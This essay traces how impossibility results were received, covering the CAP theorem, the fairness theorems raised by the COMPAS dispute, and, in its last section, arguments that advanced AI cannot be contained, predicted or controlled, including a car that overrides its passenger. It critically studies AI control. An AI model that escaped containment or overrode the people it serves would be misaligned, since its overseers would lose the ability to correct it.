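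Fox and Brewer (1999) gave the first full statement of CAP in *Harvest, yield, and scalable tolerant systems*. Under their "Strong CAP Principle", designers could pick at most two of the three properties. Their weaker principle was that stronger guarantees on two properties meant a weaker guarantee on the third. They also proposed two measures that come in degrees. Yield is the probability of completing a request, and harvest is the fraction of the data reflected in the answer. If a search engine spreads its index over 100 machines and loses one, it can still answer every query from 99 per cent of the pages.

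*Towards Robust Distributed Systems* (Brewer, 2000), a conference talk, called CAP a theorem two years before it was proved. Brewer's slides gave working examples for each pair of properties, such as single-site databases for consistency and availability, and the internet's domain name system for availability and partition tolerance. They also described the choice between ACID and BASE as a spectrum and noted that real systems mix the two. Inktomi, Brewer's company, used ACID for user profiles and for the logs that its revenue depended on. These qualifications spread less widely than the phrase "two out of three". Brewer did not always rely on CAP in his own work. *Lessons from giant-scale services* (2011), a blog post about his 2001 paper on running large internet services, notes with surprise that the paper never mentions CAP.

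By the late 2000s CAP had become a standard argument for "NoSQL" databases, many of which offered weaker consistency than traditional ones. *Brewer's CAP Theorem*, a popular account, compares Brewer's talk to a famous punk gig of 1976 and lists Amazon, eBay and Twitter among his disciples. Nygard (2012), in *Exploiting Loopholes in CAP*, called the theorem the "Theorem that Shipped 1,000 Launches".

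Some researchers and engineers read more into the CAP theorem than it proves. *Weak Consistency and CAP Implications* (2010) has a section headed "CAP Implies Weak Consistency", but the same section describes a system that stays consistent during a partition by taking the smaller group of machines offline. The theorem gives no reason to choose between that system and one that keeps answering with old data.

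### The corrections

Several databases advertised themselves as "CA" (consistent and available, but not partition tolerant). Hale (2010), in *You Can’t Sacrifice Partition Tolerance*, objected that designers can't make this choice. If a system runs on several machines, its network will sometimes fail, and a machine that has lost contact with the others must then either accept a write they won't see or refuse it. Hale, an engineer, listed partitions and other large failures he had dealt with, including one that began when a driver crashed a pickup truck into a data centre's cooling equipment.

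Hale's correction also contained an error, because he had treated a crashed machine as a kind of partition. He calculated that with 40 machines, each 99.9 per cent likely to survive some period, there is a 4 per cent chance of losing at least one. The database researcher Michael Stonebraker replied that a crash does not force a choice between consistency and availability, since a dead machine receives no requests and the others can take over. Hale agreed, but rejected Stonebraker's further claim that partitions are too rare to matter. No proof can settle that disagreement, because it is about how often networks fail.

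In 2010 Daniel Abadi, another database researcher, pointed out that many NoSQL systems gave up consistency all the time, whereas CAP justifies this only during a partition. He thought the usual reason was latency, the time a user waits for a response. Suppose a database has copies in Virginia and Ireland, and a message takes 80 milliseconds to make the round trip. If every write in Virginia must wait for Ireland to confirm it, each write takes at least 80 milliseconds, even when the network is working perfectly. Abadi's formula, PACELC, covers both cases. If there is a partition (P), the designer trades availability (A) against consistency (C); else (E), the designer trades latency (L) against consistency (C).

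This removes much of the support that CAP seemed to give to weak consistency. According to 2016 lecture notes from the University of Washington, systems that give up availability usually become unavailable only during partitions, while those that give up consistency usually do so all the time, for performance. Brooker (2014), in *Harvest and Yield*, prefers PACELC to CAP but accepts the criticisms that it is poorly formalised and that systems which favour latency normally and consistency during a partition fit it awkwardly. Yahoo's PNUTS database, for example, normally tolerates old data to reduce latency, so its "consistency" during a partition only means that consistency gets no worse.

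In 2012, Brewer conceded that "two out of three" had always been misleading. He argued that the theorem rules out only combining perfect consistency with perfect availability during partitions, which are rare, and leaves designers a great deal of freedom. In practice, the choice comes when a machine has waited too long for a reply and must either cancel the operation or go ahead and risk an inconsistency. Brewer wanted designers to plan for that moment and for the repairs afterwards. A cash machine that has lost contact with its bank can keep working but limit withdrawals to, say, 200 dollars to cap the bank's risk. If the customer has overdrawn the account, the bank charges a fee and asks for the money back.

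In *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann went further and proposed retiring CAP. He pointed out that availability, as Gilbert and Lynch defined it, has no deadline. If every partition eventually ends, Sydney can wait for the network to recover and then answer correctly, however late, and still meet the definitions of both consistency and availability. The proof therefore works only if a partition can last forever. But if one does, the copies never converge, and eventual consistency is impossible too. So the theorem as it stands does not show that eventual consistency has an advantage, though many people had used it for that purpose. Kleppmann recovered a difference between the two kinds of consistency by requiring consistency only in runs where every message eventually arrives, but he did not find the repaired result very interesting.

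His objection is correct, but the central idea still holds. If availability means answering within one second, and a partition lasts longer than that, the argument about London and Sydney works as before. However, "available" in the theorem doesn't mean the same thing as "available" in an engineer's contract, which may promise that 99.9 per cent of requests will succeed within a second.

Labels based on the exact definitions can also be unhelpful. *Please stop calling databases CP or AP* (Kleppmann, 2015) gives the example of ZooKeeper, which many systems use to coordinate their machines. By default, ZooKeeper allows reads of slightly old data, so it is not consistent in the theorem's sense. It is not available either, because machines in the minority group cannot accept writes during a partition. Yet it gives useful guarantees about the order of updates, and engineers rely on it successfully.

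Kleppmann's alternative is to ask which operations must wait for the network. He compiled the answers from earlier theorems, most of which predate CAP:

| Guarantee | Writes | Reads |
|---|---|---|
| Linearizability: reads always reflect finished writes | wait | wait |
| Sequential consistency: everyone sees one order of events, perhaps late | wait | don't wait |
| Causal consistency: everyone sees causes before their effects | don't wait | don't wait |

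Under sequential consistency, a designer can make reads wait instead of writes. Under causal consistency, nobody sees the answer to a question before the question, but two people may see unrelated posts in different orders. An operation that waits takes time proportional to the network delay, so an hour-long partition can delay it for an hour. A calendar on a phone has to keep working in a tunnel, so it needs operations that don't wait for the network. This analysis is more useful to a designer than CAP because it shows the delay each guarantee requires and applies on ordinary days as well as during partitions.

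### What came out of the debate

One line of work made weak consistency safer. In 2011 Marc Shapiro and his colleagues defined conflict-free replicated data types, which are data structures whose copies can accept updates separately and still end up the same. In a counter of "likes", for example, each machine keeps one number for every machine and increases only its own. If London records three likes during a partition and Sydney records two, London holds (3, 0) and Sydney holds (0, 2). When the connection returns, each machine keeps the larger number in each position, so both hold (3, 2), a total of 5. The result is the same if messages arrive in a different order or more than once.

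Shopping baskets are harder because customers also remove things. Amazon's early system combined two versions of a basket by keeping every item that appeared in either, so deleted items could come back. A replicated data type can avoid this by keeping a second set for deleted items and subtracting it from the first, but in the simplest version a customer can never put a deleted item back. These structures also cannot enforce a rule that depends on what is happening at other copies. If two cash machines each pay out 80 dollars from an account containing 100, the copies will later converge on a balance of minus 60 dollars.

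The CALM theorem, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity", describes in general which tasks have this problem. Joseph Hellerstein proposed it in 2010, and Tom Ameloot, Frank Neven and Jan Van den Bussche proved a version the following year. A task is monotonic if new information never invalidates an earlier conclusion. According to the theorem, machines can complete a task consistently without coordinating if and only if the task is monotonic. Coordinating here means pausing to check that no relevant information is still on its way.

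Suppose programs on different machines are stuck because A is waiting for B, B for C, and C for A. A machine that finds this loop can report it at once, because news about other programs cannot make it go away. But before deciding that a file is safe to delete because nobody is using it, the machines have to check with one another, since a late message may show that someone is using it. CALM doesn't contradict CAP, because CALM's "consistency" requires only that the machines reach the same final result, not that every read is up to date. Like CAP, CALM rules something out, but it also identifies a large class of programs that never have to choose between consistency and availability.

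Google instead kept strong consistency in Spanner, a database that spans continents. Spanner uses Paxos to make its copies of the data agree, and GPS receivers and atomic clocks to put transactions in order. Its time readings are accurate only to within a few milliseconds, so it delays each transaction's results until that uncertainty has passed. Google's engineers explained in 2012 that they would rather have programmers deal with occasional slowness than constantly write code to cope with weak guarantees.

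During a partition, a group of Spanner machines without a majority stops accepting writes, so Spanner gives up availability as the theorem defines it. Brewer, by then at Google, accepted this in 2017 but called the system "effectively CA". He argued that users can treat a system as both consistent and available if outages are very rare and partitions cause few of them. He reported availability above 99.999 per cent, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, and attributed fewer than 8 per cent of incidents to the network. User errors, such as overloading or misconfiguring the database, caused many more.

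These are Google's own figures, and they depend on a private network with many spare connections, so a small company renting machines from two providers should not expect the same. Still, they show that a system can give up CAP availability and rarely be down. Hale is right that designers cannot choose to give up partition tolerance, but a company can pay to make partitions rare.

### The slogan and the theorem

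Despite his criticism of CAP, Kleppmann credits it with encouraging engineers to explore weak consistency. *20 years later, what's left of the CAP theorem?*, a 2019 retrospective by a database engineer, calls it wrong and confusing but also "tremendously helpful" in reshaping the industry. Both judgements seem to be about the slogan, which gave many designers the permission they needed to question the assumption that every database must be strictly consistent. Few of them needed a proof about partitions that last forever.

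The documents suggest that CAP played a smaller role in the designs themselves. Amazon's 2007 paper on Dynamo, the database behind its shopping basket and the usual example of a design inspired by CAP, states the trade-off but cites older database research to support it, including an IBM report from 1979. It cites the Berkeley group's 1997 paper for the claim that ACID systems have poor availability. A year later, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, used CAP to explain eventual consistency to a wider audience. CAP seems to have served as a slogan to spread and defend the design more than as a source of it. Hale also thought that companies chose availability for business reasons, since a customer who cannot add an item to a basket will not buy it.

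So the slogan probably did more than the exact theorem to widen the range of databases that engineers would consider. It did little to help them choose among those databases. To choose, they needed the finer distinctions in Kleppmann's table, the methods developed in response to FLP, and measurements of their own networks. Brooker compares CAP to a fence around the possible designs, and harvest and yield to the shape of the land inside it.

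The slogan has also stayed in use despite the corrections. Kleppmann's 2017 textbook, *Designing Data-Intensive Applications*, discusses "the unhelpful CAP theorem" and advises readers to avoid it. *Managing Critical State*, a chapter of Google's reliability handbook, tells engineers to work out what consistency and availability mean for their application. But *Partition tolerance in distributed systems* (Patino, 2025), written for the database company Aerospike, still sorts systems into CP and AP, though like Hale it treats partition tolerance as compulsory. In 2014 Aerospike, like Brewer, had described the three properties as more a matter of degree than of yes or no.

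CAP is a poor test of whether engineers discount results that offer no alternative, because Brewer had an alternative running before he stated the principle. But its history does show that offering an alternative may not be enough to get a result noticed. In 1982 Fischer, who co-wrote FLP, and Alan Michael published *Sacrificing Serializability to Attain High Availability of Data in an Unreliable Network*, which set out much the same trade-off and gave a method for keeping a shared list usable while machines were out of contact. Kleppmann lists it among the early work whose lesson others rediscovered around 2000, when the growth of the web had given many companies a commercial reason to care.

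## How did the algorithmic fairness field receive its impossibility theorems?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated predictions and decisions treat groups of people fairly. Researchers in the field accepted its best-known impossibility theorems within months, because the theorems answered a question people were already arguing about in public.

The argument was over COMPAS, a score that many American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), calls 1 to 4 low risk. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method behind a May 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. The journalists compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the next two years, and counted every score above 4 as higher risk.

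| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested again, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not arrested again, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Arrested again, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Arrested again, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

COMPAS gave higher-risk scores to 45 per cent of the black defendants who were not arrested again, against 23 per cent of the white ones. It gave low scores to 28 per cent of the black defendants who were arrested again, against 48 per cent of the white ones. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that a score is fair if it means the same thing for everyone, and on that measure the groups hardly differed: 63 per cent of the black defendants with higher-risk scores were arrested again, as were 59 per cent of the white ones.

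The two sides had little to dispute about the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a mistake that had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent, but correcting it barely changes the error rates the journalists criticised.

### The theorems

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave an equation that connects the two sides' measures:

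FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- p is the base rate, the proportion of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the proportion of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the proportion of non-reoffenders whom the score rates high risk.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the proportion of reoffenders whom the score rates low risk.

Northpointe wanted equal PPVs, and ProPublica wanted equal FPRs and FNRs. If the base rates differ, an imperfect score cannot deliver all three.

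Suppose a score is used on two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 70 per cent of the people it flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.7), and it misses 30 per cent of reoffenders (an FNR of 0.3). In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the score flags 350 of them. To have a PPV of 0.7, it must also flag 150 of the 500 who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 30 per cent. In the second group the base rate is 0.3. The score flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and 90 of the other 700 people, so the false positive rate is about 12.9 per cent. To lower the first group's rate to 12.9 per cent with the same PPV, the score would have to miss 70 per cent of that group's reoffenders instead of 30 per cent.

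In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Because these rates differed and COMPAS had roughly equal PPVs for the two groups, its error rates were bound to be unequal.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions:

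- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, 30 per cent reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: the average score of non-reoffenders is the same in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: the average score of reoffenders is the same in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its non-reoffenders, and y the average score of its reoffenders. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so (1−p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1−p)x = p(1−y). Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

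The proof does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it also applies to a judge's private estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to one of the two exceptions. They deliberately did not recommend which condition to give up.

### Why researchers accepted the result so quickly

The paper by Kleinberg and colleagues appeared online four months after the COMPAS investigation, and Chouldechova's followed a month later. ProPublica's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* reported that four groups of scholars had independently reached the same conclusion. Some had hoped to reach a different one. "We thought, can we fix it?" Kleinberg recalled. He and his co-authors downloaded the journalists' data and found that they couldn't fix it.

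Like Arrow's theorem, the fairness theorems show that nothing can meet all of a set of reasonable conditions. Unlike welfare economists, who had to be persuaded that Arrow's conditions were their own, each side in the fairness debate had already published its condition and was defending it. The theorems showed how both sides could be right about the numbers, so neither had to retract anything. They were also easy to check, since the data were public and the algebra is short.

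An ongoing dispute probably drew attention to the impossibility theorems. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, found that specialists in educational and hiring tests had developed similar, and sometimes identical, definitions of fairness decades earlier, but that later researchers had largely overlooked some of their insights.

The theorems offered no constructive alternative, but this did not slow their reception. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro published one separately in October 2016, a method for equalising error rates, which is possible if one gives up calibration.

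People who agreed on the mathematics still disagreed about what it meant. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* (January 2017) presented the new research to defence lawyers as support for a racial bias challenge to COMPAS. The claim in the title is true only if bias means unequal error rates. Someone who thinks bias means miscalibration could say that it is avoidable and that COMPAS had largely avoided it. The research helps defence lawyers argue that the disparity in error rates followed from a choice of design, but a prosecutor could cite the same theorem to argue that the disparity is no sign of a defect.

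### Choosing one measure

Most specialists in risk assessment chose calibration. Without it, a score of 7 indicates different levels of risk for different racial groups, and a judge who knows this has a reason to consider race when reading the score.

In 2021, the philosopher Brian Hedden defended this choice on more general grounds. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (Raghavan, 2024), a survey by one of the theorem's discoverers, summarises his argument. An algorithm can make the best possible predictions from the available information, without being influenced by group membership, and still have unequal error rates, even when the base rates are equal. Hedden thinks such an algorithm is not unfair, and concludes that fairness cannot require equal error rates.

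To illustrate, suppose that half the coins in one room land heads 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent. In a second room, the figures are 60 and 40 per cent. Each coin has its chance of heads printed on it. Overall, half the coins in each room land heads, and the most accurate rule is to predict heads when the printed chance is above 50 per cent. Of the coins that land tails, this rule gets 10 per cent wrong in the first room and 40 per cent in the second. The same rule applies in both rooms, and the error rates differ because the second room's coins are harder to predict.

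This is a convincing argument that a fair predictor can have unequal error rates. It is less helpful for deciding whether a court may fairly act on the predictions, because a wrong prediction about a coin doesn't send anyone to jail. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman objects that calibration concerns what we should believe, while fairness concerns what we do. Chouldechova shows that if a high score adds a fixed penalty, the average difference in penalty between people in two groups who would not reoffend is that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the Broward County figures and a penalty of 30 extra days in jail, black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend about six more days in jail, on average, than white defendants who would not have reoffended.

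Those who care most about unequal error rates can equalise them instead. Chouldechova tried this by changing how the COMPAS scores were interpreted, so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. ProPublica reported that the predictive value stayed at 59 per cent for white defendants and rose from 63 to 69 per cent for black defendants. "You would have to treat people differently," she said of making outcomes equal. That is a legal problem as well as a moral one, because in many cases American discrimination law would forbid a court to set a higher cutoff for black defendants.

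### Accepting small gaps

The theorems require exact or nearly exact equality, but few people would call a score unfair because of a gap of one percentage point. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) counted the combinations of PPV, FPR and FNR that are arithmetically possible for two groups. When they allowed the groups to differ by up to five percentage points on each measure, they found many solutions as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

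Bell and colleagues then looked for solutions in five real datasets: Ukrainian exam results, Portuguese school grades, Taiwanese loans, Bangladeshi diabetes records and American census surveys. For each one, a program searched for a set of people to select, such as students to receive extra tutoring, that would keep all three measures similar across groups. They counted two groups' rates as similar if one was between 0.8 and 1.2 times the other. They used ratios because a five-point margin is too generous when rates are low, and would treat false positive rates of 0.2 and 4 per cent as equal. Of 32 combinations of an outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race, only three had no solution however many people were selected.

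Whether the program found a solution did not depend only on the size of the gap in base rates. It found none for the Ukrainian language exam, where the rates for girls and boys were 4.3 and 10.7 per cent, but it found solutions for long journeys to work, where the rates for racial groups ranged from 49 to 69 per cent. Chouldechova's equation helps to explain this, because it contains the odds, p/(1−p), rather than the base rate, p. Raising the base rate from 5 to 15 per cent more than triples the odds, while raising it from 45 to 55 per cent increases them by only about half.

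In the experiment, the program knew everyone's outcome when it chose whom to select, which no real predictor does. Bell and colleagues limited this advantage by requiring 30 per cent of each selection to be mistakes, but the program could still choose which mistakes to make. They therefore showed that a fair selection is mathematically possible, but not that anyone could find one using the information available when the selection is made. They acknowledge that finding models that can do this is an open problem.

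They did not test COMPAS, but Chouldechova's reinterpretation of its scores gives a rough idea of what they might have found. When the error rates are about equal, the predictive values are 69 and 59 per cent. The 10-point gap exceeds a five-point margin, but the values pass the ratio test because 69 is about 1.17 times 59. The result therefore depends on which tolerance is used, and someone has to justify that choice to the defendants.

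Other relaxations change where the conditions apply. Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar showed that, under certain circumstances, scores can be calibrated while the decisions based on them have equal error rates. Raghavan points out that this works only if the judge mechanically applies a cutoff. Other researchers have the software decide only some cases and pass the rest to a person. If the two groups have equal base rates among the cases it decides, the software can meet every condition, but the theorem still applies to the software and the person together.

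### Rejecting the measures

Sam Corbett-Davies helped prove one version of the incompatibility but came to think it mattered less than people supposed. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes the theorems as showing conflicts between "various problematic fairness criteria" rather than a deeper limit on fair prediction.

They object to requiring equal error rates because these rates depend on people whose risk is far from the cutoff. Suppose a court detains everyone whose risk is above 50 per cent, and one group has 100 people with a 60 per cent risk and 100 with a 20 per cent risk. The court detains the first 100, of whom 40 would not have reoffended. The whole group has 120 people who would not reoffend, so its false positive rate is 40 out of 120, or 33 per cent. If the group gains 200 more people with a 20 per cent risk, the court treats everyone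 as before, but the rate falls to 14 per cent. The police could therefore lower a group's false positive rate by arresting more of its low-risk members.

Calibration does not guarantee fairness either. A bank that wants to avoid lending to a minority could score applicants only by neighbourhood and ignore their income and credit history. If minority and other applicants in the same neighbourhood default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, but the bank is turning away creditworthy people because of where they live. Ignoring group membership does not help. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk of reoffending.

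Corbett-Davies and Goel would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using group membership if it helps, and apply one cutoff to everybody. The cutoff comes from weighing the benefit of preventing a crime against the cost of detaining someone. If the benefit is twice the cost, the court should detain people whose risk is at least 50 per cent.

This is a fairly strong denial that the theorems are relevant, because it gives reasons for dropping the conditions and offers a rule to use instead. Its weak point is the estimate of risk. Courts have data on arrests, not crimes, and the police may arrest black people more often than white people for the same behaviour. If they do, the estimate will be wrong about crime even when it predicts arrests accurately. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this and suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which seem less prone to the problem.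 But as long as the problem remains, unequal error rates are a useful warning. Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl have shown that when the data are biased in certain ways, requiring more equal error rates can make predictions more accurate.

### Changing the decision around the score

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the dilemma seems so severe only because researchers look at a single decision and treat everything around it as fixed. Even a perfectly accurate risk score, which would satisfy both sides in the COMPAS dispute, would send more black defendants to jail if past discrimination had left them at higher risk of offending.

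He proposes that governments reduce the inequalities that make base rates differ, which would bring the world closer to the theorem's exception for equal base rates. He also proposes making the decisions less harmful, for instance by offering support to high-risk defendants instead of detaining them. As Raghavan notes, the theorem still applies to a score that decides who gets support, but a mistaken offer of help does much less damage than a mistaken detention.

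"Escape" is a little strong for this, because Green leaves the theorem intact and changes the purpose for which people wanted the score. The purpose is often the better thing to change, but reducing inequality between groups may take decades, and judges have to decide about the defendants in front of them today. For those decisions they still need a cutoff, or a policy of not using predictions at all.

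### Was the theorem an excuse for doing nothing?

There is little evidence that the impossibility theorem was used as an excuse for inaction. Officials in Broward County told ProPublica that neither its investigation nor the research that followed had changed how they used COMPAS, but the report does not give their reasons. Northpointe did not need the theorem to excuse the unequal error rates, because it had called them "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" before the proofs appeared. Green warns that the usual framing leaves reformers with a choice between superficially fair algorithms and the status quo. This is a plausible account of how the theorem could encourage inaction, but he cites no cases of officials who gave up because of it.

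The theorem may also have discouraged researchers from working on several fairness measures at once. Bell and colleagues say that most methods for reducing bias enforce only one measure, or at most two, partly because of the theorem. If so, the field read too much into it, since a proof that three measures cannot all be exactly equal across groups is no reason to stop trying to keep all three gaps small. But they offer this as an observation about their field, and researchers might work with one measure because it is simpler.

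Opponents of risk scores have used the theorem to argue against them. In 2020 the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, filed a brief with Pennsylvania's Supreme Court opposing risk scores in Philadelphia's bail system. It argued that no technical method could overcome the conflict between measures of racial fairness, which it called "currently irreconcilable". That is a good reply to anyone who promises a score that is fair by every measure, but it is no reason to prefer a judge's intuition, since the theorem applies to that too. The brief's argument works only if the court stops basing bail on predictions altogether, which some legal scholars support for other reasons.

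### Recent work

Researchers in 2026 treat the incompatibility as settled and are studying its size, scope and assumptions. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no result with an equation for the total amount of unfairness. A model's errors, and how they relate to differences in base rates, determine that total, and the equation shows how the different kinds of unfairness constrain one another. This is more useful to a designer than the original theorem, because people's worries about unfairness also come in degrees.

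Other researchers have extended the impossibility theorems. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends them from particular combinations of fairness criteria to every finite checklist of criteria, and *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) covers systems that predict quantities or generate content.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) relaxes the easily missed assumption that base rates stay the same whatever rule the court adopts. If people respond to the rule, a designer can choose one that equalizes error rates and predictive values across groups, even when the groups face different circumstances. By Chouldechova's equation, an imperfect rule can do this only if it leads both groups to offend at the same rate. The paper proves that such rules exist in a model of how people behave, but a court would need to know a great deal about real defendants to find one.

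The theorem also matters to regulators. According to Green, rules for government algorithms often require a test for bias. Since a score can pass one reasonable test and fail another, a rule that does not name the measure lets whoever runs the test choose it.

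## How have general claims that AI cannot be controlled been received?

Most AI safety researchers think that controlling advanced AI is a solvable problem, as Roman Yampolskiy acknowledged in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is one of a few writers who think they can prove otherwise. Their claims have been received much less warmly than the fairness theorems, probably in part because researchers have not agreed on a goal. In the COMPAS dispute, each side had published the condition it cared about. Yampolskiy found more than thirty definitions of the control problem and then added his own, defining it as the problem of how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence.

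### Checking every program

The oldest argument comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. If such a checker existed, someone could use it to write a second program that reads the text of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. The second program then does the opposite, running forever if the result is yes and stopping if it is no. When given its own text, the second program would stop only if it didn't stop, so the checker cannot exist.

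In a paper circulated in 2016 and published in 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and his colleagues applied Turing's halting problem to dangerous AI. They asked whether a program could decide if another program would harm people. For any program T and input I, one can write a new program that runs T on I in a sealed simulation and harms someone if T ever finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when T stops, so a checker that could recognise harm in every program would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Their definition of containing a dangerous AI includes recognising harm in advance, so no program can contain every AI either.

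Rice's theorem, from 1953, is more general. It shows that no program can correctly sort all programs by any "non-trivial" property of what they do, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. Karl von Wendt and Remmelt Ellen, who summarised Yampolskiy's paper for the online forum LessWrong, described safety as "the most non-trivial property possible". But non-triviality has no degrees in the theorem, so printing the letter A is as non-trivial as being safe.

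These proofs are sound, but they rule out only a safety checker that works for every program. Yampolskiy himself notes that Alfonseca's theorem holds only for arbitrary programs, and engineers don't have to accept arbitrary programs. They can write a program together with a proof of how it behaves, and refuse to run anything that lacks one. For example, a program always stops if each of its loops repeats a fixed number of times, and showing this doesn't require Turing's checker. Engineers can also let a checker answer "don't know". Rice's theorem then implies that it will reject some safe programs, which is wasteful but not dangerous.

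To conclude from this that no safe AI is possible, someone would have to show that every highly capable AI is among the programs for which no such proof exists, and nobody has. But nobody has written such a proof for a highly capable AI either, and doing so would require an exact definition of harm and a good description of the world. One paper that Yampolskiy quotes does not rule out proving an AI safe by hand, but says this is probably not feasible, partly because people would have to repeat the proof for each version of the code. This practical difficulty is a better reason for pessimism than undecidability.

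Some people reply, correctly, that Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. But this doesn't help much. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so it must stop or begin to repeat itself within 2^n steps. With only 300 bits, that limit already exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### An order to disobey

Yampolskiy's own proof begins with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. He distinguishes four kinds of control by how the car responds:

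- Explicit control: it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Implicit control: it stops at the first safe place.
- Aligned control: it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Delegated control: it doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good.

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control by imagining that the AI is given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order. He objects to delegated control because it puts the AI in charge instead of people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, had proposed an AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy replies that these improved people would not be us, and that we might not survive the change. He treats implicit and aligned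 control as mixtures of the two extremes, explicit and delegated control, and argues that these mixtures trade safety against control and guarantee neither.

The paradox proves that nothing, including a butler, can obey every order if orders may refer to themselves. A car that reports that it can't interpret such an order has not endangered anyone. The paradox disappears if we only require the AI to obey orders that can be obeyed. Implicit and aligned control are closer to what designers want, and for those Yampolskiy asserts a trade-off without proving that every point along it is unsafe.

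He adds a proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence, an AI more intelligent than any person. Anyone who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions and would then be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition. This rules out predicting each action, but people often predict results without predicting actions. A weak chess player can be confident of losing to a strong program without foreseeing any of its moves. Safety requires predicting that certain results will not occur, which the proof does not address.

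Much of the paper collects limits from other fields, along with narrower results about particular methods, such as inferring people's goals from their behaviour. Yampolskiy writes that a solution to the control problem would imply that several established results are wrong. This would follow only if every way of controlling AI had to solve one of the problems that those results show to be unsolvable. For example, he uses the good regulator theorem from control theory. Von Wendt and Ellen summarise it as requiring every good regulator to be a model of the system it regulates, and they conclude that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model one. But *Impossibility Results in AI*, the survey that Yampolskiy wrote with Mario Brcic a year later, points out that the theorem concerns the simplest of the optimal regulators, and that a sufficiently good regulator need not be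 optimal. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room comfortable with only a very crude model of the room.

The survey is generally more careful than the earlier paper. It lists more than forty results, including Arrow's theorem and the fairness theorems, and sorts them by what causes the impossibility. Deduction covers results like Turing's. Induction is the difficulty of choosing among many theories that fit limited experience, and indistinguishability arises when different causes produce identical data. The other two categories are trade-offs and intractability, which means that a task needs too much time or memory. Brcic and Yampolskiy also record how well each result has been proved. These are their ratings of five broad claims about AI:

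| Claim | Proved? | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can contain it | Yes | None given |
| Nobody can reliably interrupt it | No | Shown only under limited assumptions |
| Nobody can predict it if it is superhuman | Yes, but not rigorously | Depends on the definition of "superhuman" |
| Nobody can fully explain it | No | Treats an explanation as a proof |
| Nobody can control it | Yes, but not rigorously | "Under degenerate conditions" |

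They conclude that the deductive results rule out a 100 per cent guarantee of security. This conclusion is reasonable, and much weaker than Yampolskiy's 2020 claim that no design for a controlled superintelligence exists. He would say that the difference hardly matters when human extinction is at stake, because he thinks partial safety against that kind of risk is impossible. Yet he ends the 2020 paper by saying that we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts, which is worth doing only if partial safety has some value.

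### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on anyone who says control is possible, and would ideally like them to produce a working method. He says it is standard practice in computer science to show that a problem is solvable before investing in it. This overstates the practice, since many computer scientists work on problems that nobody knows to be solvable.

The demand is sensible as a rule about who may build a superintelligence, just as drug companies have to show a drug is safe before they sell it. But the lack of a proof that control is possible is weak evidence that it is impossible, which nobody has proved either. Yampolskiy quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks early failures to solve a problem reveal little about its difficulty unless they produce proofs of impossibility. He also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling safe AI impossible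 is a claim about every possible design for a mind, which a single counterexample would refute.

Yampolskiy says that only a mathematical proof that safe AI is possible could definitively disprove his findings. But a critic can defeat a proof without proving the opposite, by finding a step that doesn't follow, even if the conclusion later turns out to be true.

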